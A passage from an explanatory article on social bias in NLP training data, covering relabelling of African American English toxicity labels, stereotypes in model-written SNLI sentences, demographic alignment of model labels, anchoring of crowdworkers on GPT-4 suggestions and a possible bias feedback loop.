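| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.8 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

The baseline for comparison is the model trained on a random third of the data, which narrowed the gap between Black and White authors slightly more than the dialect-only model did. Training on the hard examples reduced false positives on AAE by three points but hardly changed the racial gap. Only AFLite narrowed that gap clearly more than random selection did, and it did not reduce the false positives.

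The filters did more to reduce bias tied to a few words. A model trained in the ordinary way wrongly flagged 10.2% of harmless tweets that mentioned a minority group in neutral terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and training on the hard third reduced this to 6.3%. A dialect, however, runs through the spelling, grammar and vocabulary of a whole tweet, and it isn't an accident of one writing task, as the word "outdoors" was in SNLI. Zhou and colleagues argue that bias against AAE reflects attitudes in society, and if workers apply those attitudes consistently, the biased examples won't stand out enough for a filter to find them.

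Developers who measure the bias left in a dataset still need to test the model trained on it. In these results, the easy third of the data had a stronger link between dialect and toxicity than the full dataset, and the model trained on it was the most biased. But the hard third had the weakest link, and the model trained on it still treated Black and White authors nearly as unequally as the ordinary model did.

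### Correcting the labels

The last row of the table comes from a small demonstration by Zhou and colleagues, who assumed that a tweet in AAE and the same message in White-aligned English deserve the same label. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four sample translations and had it translate the AAE tweets. If workers had called a tweet toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%.

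With that change, false positives on AAE fell by four points and the racial gap by about a third, more than any other method achieved. F1 also fell by 0.7 points, though it was measured against test labels that probably contain the same bias.

Some improvement was guaranteed, because the procedure could only make labels for AAE more lenient. Changing 954 AAE labels at random would also have taught the model to flag the dialect less, so the improvement doesn't show that the changes were correct. Three of the researchers checked 50 of them and on average agreed with 84%, which suggests that around 150 of the 954 were mistakes. GPT-3 also tended to clean up the language, such as by turning a swearword into "like", so a translation could be less offensive than the original for reasons other than dialect. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the procedure in practice and recommend recruiting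 AAE speakers or experts on the dialect.

Relabelling a whole dataset may be too slow and expensive, as developers often object, but most of the suspect labels are on the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic. If five AAE speakers judged each of these tweets and spent ten seconds on each, the work would take about 115 hours. At $15 an hour, it would cost about $1,700, plus platform fees and the effort of finding AAE speakers, since no platform records workers' dialects. The same speakers should also judge a similar number of toxic-labelled tweets in other dialects, which would double the cost. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether they understood the AAE tweets better than the original workers did or were more tolerant of swearing.

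## Replacing crowdworkers with language models

Because recruiting suitable annotators takes time and money, many developers now have a language model write or label their data instead. This avoids the incentives that can lead crowdworkers to rush to earn more or hide opinions to protect their approval ratings. But language models learn stereotypes from human text, and when one model replaces thousands of workers, the whole dataset reflects that model's tendencies.

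### Sentences written by models

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote true, possibly true and false sentences for a third of SNLI's training captions, producing 133,629 sentence pairs. The researchers also tried Google's PaLM 2 but dropped it after disagreeing with 23% of its labels in a sample.

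They then trained BERT to guess the label without seeing the caption. It was right 72% of the time on the crowdworkers' sentences and 86% to 96% on the models'. The table shows one reason. It gives each writer's most frequent telltale word, meaning one that appeared under a single label at least 80% of the time. The last column is a rough calculation from the published word counts.

| Writer | Labels the researchers agreed with | Telltale word | Label | Share of that label's sentences with the word |
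|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 93% | sleeping | False | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | swimming | False | 34% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | person | True | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% | The (capitalised) | False | 70% |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The phrase is a sensible way to contradict a photo of people doing something on land, just as "sleeping" was for the crowdworkers, but GPT-4 favoured a single phrase, whereas SNLI's 2,500 writers favoured different ones. GPT-4's labels were also at least as accurate as the crowdworkers', so a requester who checked only for wrong labels would not have noticed the repetition.

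The comparison is somewhat unfair because SNLI's workers could ask questions and had been warned against reusing sentences, while the models got a single prompt and started afresh with each caption. GPT-4 therefore had no record of how often it had already mentioned the pool. Proebsting and Poliak also deliberately left the model-written text unfiltered, although most projects that rely on such text filter it. Showing a model its recent sentences, or varying the prompt, might remove many of these clues.

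A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences but only 72% on new sentences by crowdworkers. GPT-4 may have learned the crowdworkers' habits from SNLI, which had been public for years. Or the task may lead any writer to the same shortcuts, such as making a caption vaguer to get a true sentence. Outright copying is unlikely, because sentences written for the same caption and label shared only a fifth of their words on average.

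The models also reproduced familiar gender stereotypes. Using the same measure of word association as the original SNLI study, Proebsting and Poliak found that GPT-4's sentences linked "woman" with "oven", "baking" and "heels", and "men" with "suits", "football" and "gym". Mistral linked "woman" with "baby" and "men" with "boxing". A few associations went against stereotype, such as "scientist" with "woman" in Llama's and Mistral's true sentences, but none of these was statistically significant. The lists only rank words, so they can't show whether the models stereotyped more or less than the crowdworkers did.

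Racial bias is harder to assess because race came up much less often in the models' text than in the crowdworkers', and the words most associated with ethnic terms were mostly uninformative ones like "is" and "the". Perhaps the models seldom swapped ethnicities the way crowdworkers did.

All three models date from 2023 and are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current models. But greater ability wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a model that writes each sentence in isolation can produce the same good answer every time.

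### Whose judgments a model's labels match

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. They worded each prompt three ways and compared the resulting 75,223 labels with those of individual annotators whose demographics were known.

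The differences between groups were small, with results ranging from 46% to 55% on a scale where 50% means that a model agrees equally with both groups. Models agreed more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but less in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern.

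That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The analysis counted exact matches on a five-point scale, so a rating one point off was treated the same as one four points off. It also divided race into White and everyone else, which could hide a difference specific to Black annotators. And it doesn't appear to allow for some people rating more strictly than others, so the change of direction between datasets could be partly chance.

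Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared whole distributions of ratings instead. They tested 23 open models on three tasks: rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets, all from 1 to 5. For each text, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each rating and compared these probabilities with a group's actual ratings:

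similarity = 1 − D / 4

D is the average number of scale points the model's probabilities would have to move to match the group. If half of a group rates a comment 2 and the other half rates it 4, a model that gives each of those ratings a 50% probability scores 1. A model that gives a rating of 3 a 100% probability scores 0.75, although its average rating is the same.

When the prompt included no demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. On average, the models' similarity to White annotators exceeded their similarity to Black annotators by 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for base models, which lack that training. These gaps equal about 0.2 and 0.4 points on the rating scale.

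Part of the gap is noise, because each text had about six ratings and a single person often represented a whole minority group. In the example, the model that matched the group perfectly would score only 0.75 against any one member. When Occhipinti and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of annotators, the gaps shrank, but the groups stayed in the same order for the instruction-trained models and most of the base models.

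The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the offensiveness and politeness ratings that Pei and Jurgens had collected, and both found models slightly closer to White annotators on them. Because they share these ratings, the studies aren't independent evidence, and their offensiveness results rest on the same 35 or so Black participants.

### Telling the model whom to imitate

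A developer could try to correct a model's leaning by telling it to answer as someone with a given profile, such as a Black woman. In Occhipinti and colleagues' tests, such profiles brought base models' answers closer to those of every group. But they moved the answers of instruction-trained models, which developers would normally use for labelling, further from those of Black, Asian and female annotators. Similarity fell most on offensiveness, by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women.

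The table shows, in points on the five-point scale, how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings differed from the overall average and how far the profile shifted the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Profile | Group's actual difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| White | -0.07 | -0.10 |
| Asian | -0.01 | +0.04 |
| Woman | +0.01 | +0.16 |
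| Man | +0.02 | -0.02 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators by about half and produced one for women that was absent among the human annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as the models reproducing a stereotype of who takes offence. The 0.21 figure is itself uncertain, because a few strict annotators could account for much of it.

Similarity to human ratings fell partly because of where the models' ratings started, not only because of stereotypes. On offensiveness, almost any rise in a model's ratings took them further from people's, whichever group it was imitating. On politeness, the models started well below human ratings, so a rise brought them closer. Asian annotators gave emails slightly lower politeness ratings than average, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings. Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the right direction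 for the group named. A gain in similarity may therefore just come from correcting a model that rates everything too low.

Neither study compared the models with the crowds they would replace. The majority vote of a mostly White pool also leans towards White annotators' views, and a model might lean less. The studies also didn't sort the texts by dialect, so it is unclear whether models wrongly flag tweets in AAE more or less often than crowdworkers do. Munir and colleagues cite research suggesting a similar gap for disabled people, who recognised subtle prejudice against their community that language models underestimated.

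### Workers who use a model themselves

Requesters who pay crowdworkers for human writing may get a language model's writing instead. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), whom Proebsting and Poliak cite, estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers on a summarisation task had probably used a language model.

Newer figures vary widely. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a model for open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues' figure for weekly ChatGPT users on Prolific was only 1%. The two results are compatible because the first counts people and the second counts submissions, so someone who used a model once counts fully in the first figure and hardly at all in the second. The task also matters, since a summary is particularly easy to hand over to a model.

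Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a model. This doesn't show how many workers use a model, because one suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to say yes, and other researchers may have missed such answers. The usual signs were a typical AI style and very fast work, neither of which is proof. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers said they used AI for parts of the survey.

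Workers who consult the same model no longer write independently. If one model supplied a third of a dataset's sentences, the dataset would be as exposed to individual quirks as if nine people had each written an equal share, even if thousands of workers had been paid. Capping each worker's contribution wouldn't help, because the model's sentences would come through many accounts. Fourteen of the 44 researchers had noticed very similar answers from different workers.

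### Workers who check a model's suggestions

Other projects use a model openly and pay people to check its output. Munir and colleagues argue that this leads to anchoring, because confirming a plausible suggestion takes less effort than disagreeing with it. They cite six studies for this and ran no experiment of their own. They add that once a dataset has millions of examples, people can only spot-check it.

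*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a direct test. Prolific workers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups each saw GPT-4's suggestions in one format, which was plain text, text identified as coming from AI, or highlights already on the screen.

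When workers did not see GPT-4's suggested themes, majorities chose 40% of them. When workers did see them, majorities chose 81% to 87%, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. All five workers endorsed a suggestion 8% of the time when unaided and 38% of the time when it was highlighted. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 excerpts to 19 when workers saw plain-text suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

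Some of this may be improvement, since a worker with 20 themes to consider can easily overlook one, and a suggestion can remind them of it. The experiment can't show whether workers were reminded of a theme or deferred to the suggestion, because these themes have no agreed right answers. Adding some deliberately wrong suggestions would have helped to tell the two apart.

Schroeder and colleagues didn't measure social bias either, but their result suggests how it could pass from a model's labels into a dataset. If a model marked a friendly greeting in AAE as offensive, a worker who didn't know the dialect would have little reason to object. Munir and colleagues recommend giving experts from the community concerned a veto over automated labels. That would help only if those experts were less inclined than ordinary workers to accept a model's suggestions, which Schroeder and colleagues didn't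 test.

### A possible feedback loop

Together, these practices could form a loop in which crowdworkers' data trains a model, the model writes or labels the next dataset, people approve most of what it produces, and the resulting dataset trains another model. Munir and colleagues warn that such a loop would shut out dissenting views, but they base the warning on other research and didn't measure the effect.

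Researchers have demonstrated several of the steps separately, using different tasks and models and studying different kinds of bias. Crowdworkers wrote stereotypes into SNLI, and classifiers trained on crowdsourced labels flagged AAE too often. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral wrote stereotyped sentences when given the crowdworkers' task, and workers adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's association of women with baking could come from almost anywhere in its training text, so it isn't evidence that the stereotype came from crowdsourced data. None of these studies trained a new model on the model-written or model-assisted data and checked whether its stereotypes were stronger than before.

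Taori and Hashimoto's calculation showed that how far a bias could grow depends on how much independent human judgment enters in each round. Anchoring makes the human share smaller than it looks. Suppose people label half of the data, but see a model's suggestion first and repeat it four times out of five. Only a tenth of the labels then reflect independent judgment, and the upper limit on the total bias rises from two to ten times the amount added in one round. The actual bias may be smaller, but a developer who counted every label checked by a person as human would set the limit five times too low.

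Ordinary tests might not reveal that bias has grown. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when they scored its answers against labels from unaided workers, but 0.79 when they scored the same answers against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. To avoid this, developers can have a test set labeled only by people who never see a model's suggestions. If the test set is meant to detect bias against a dialect or a social group, some of those people should speak the dialect or belong to the group, because unaided workers can still share a prejudice with the model.
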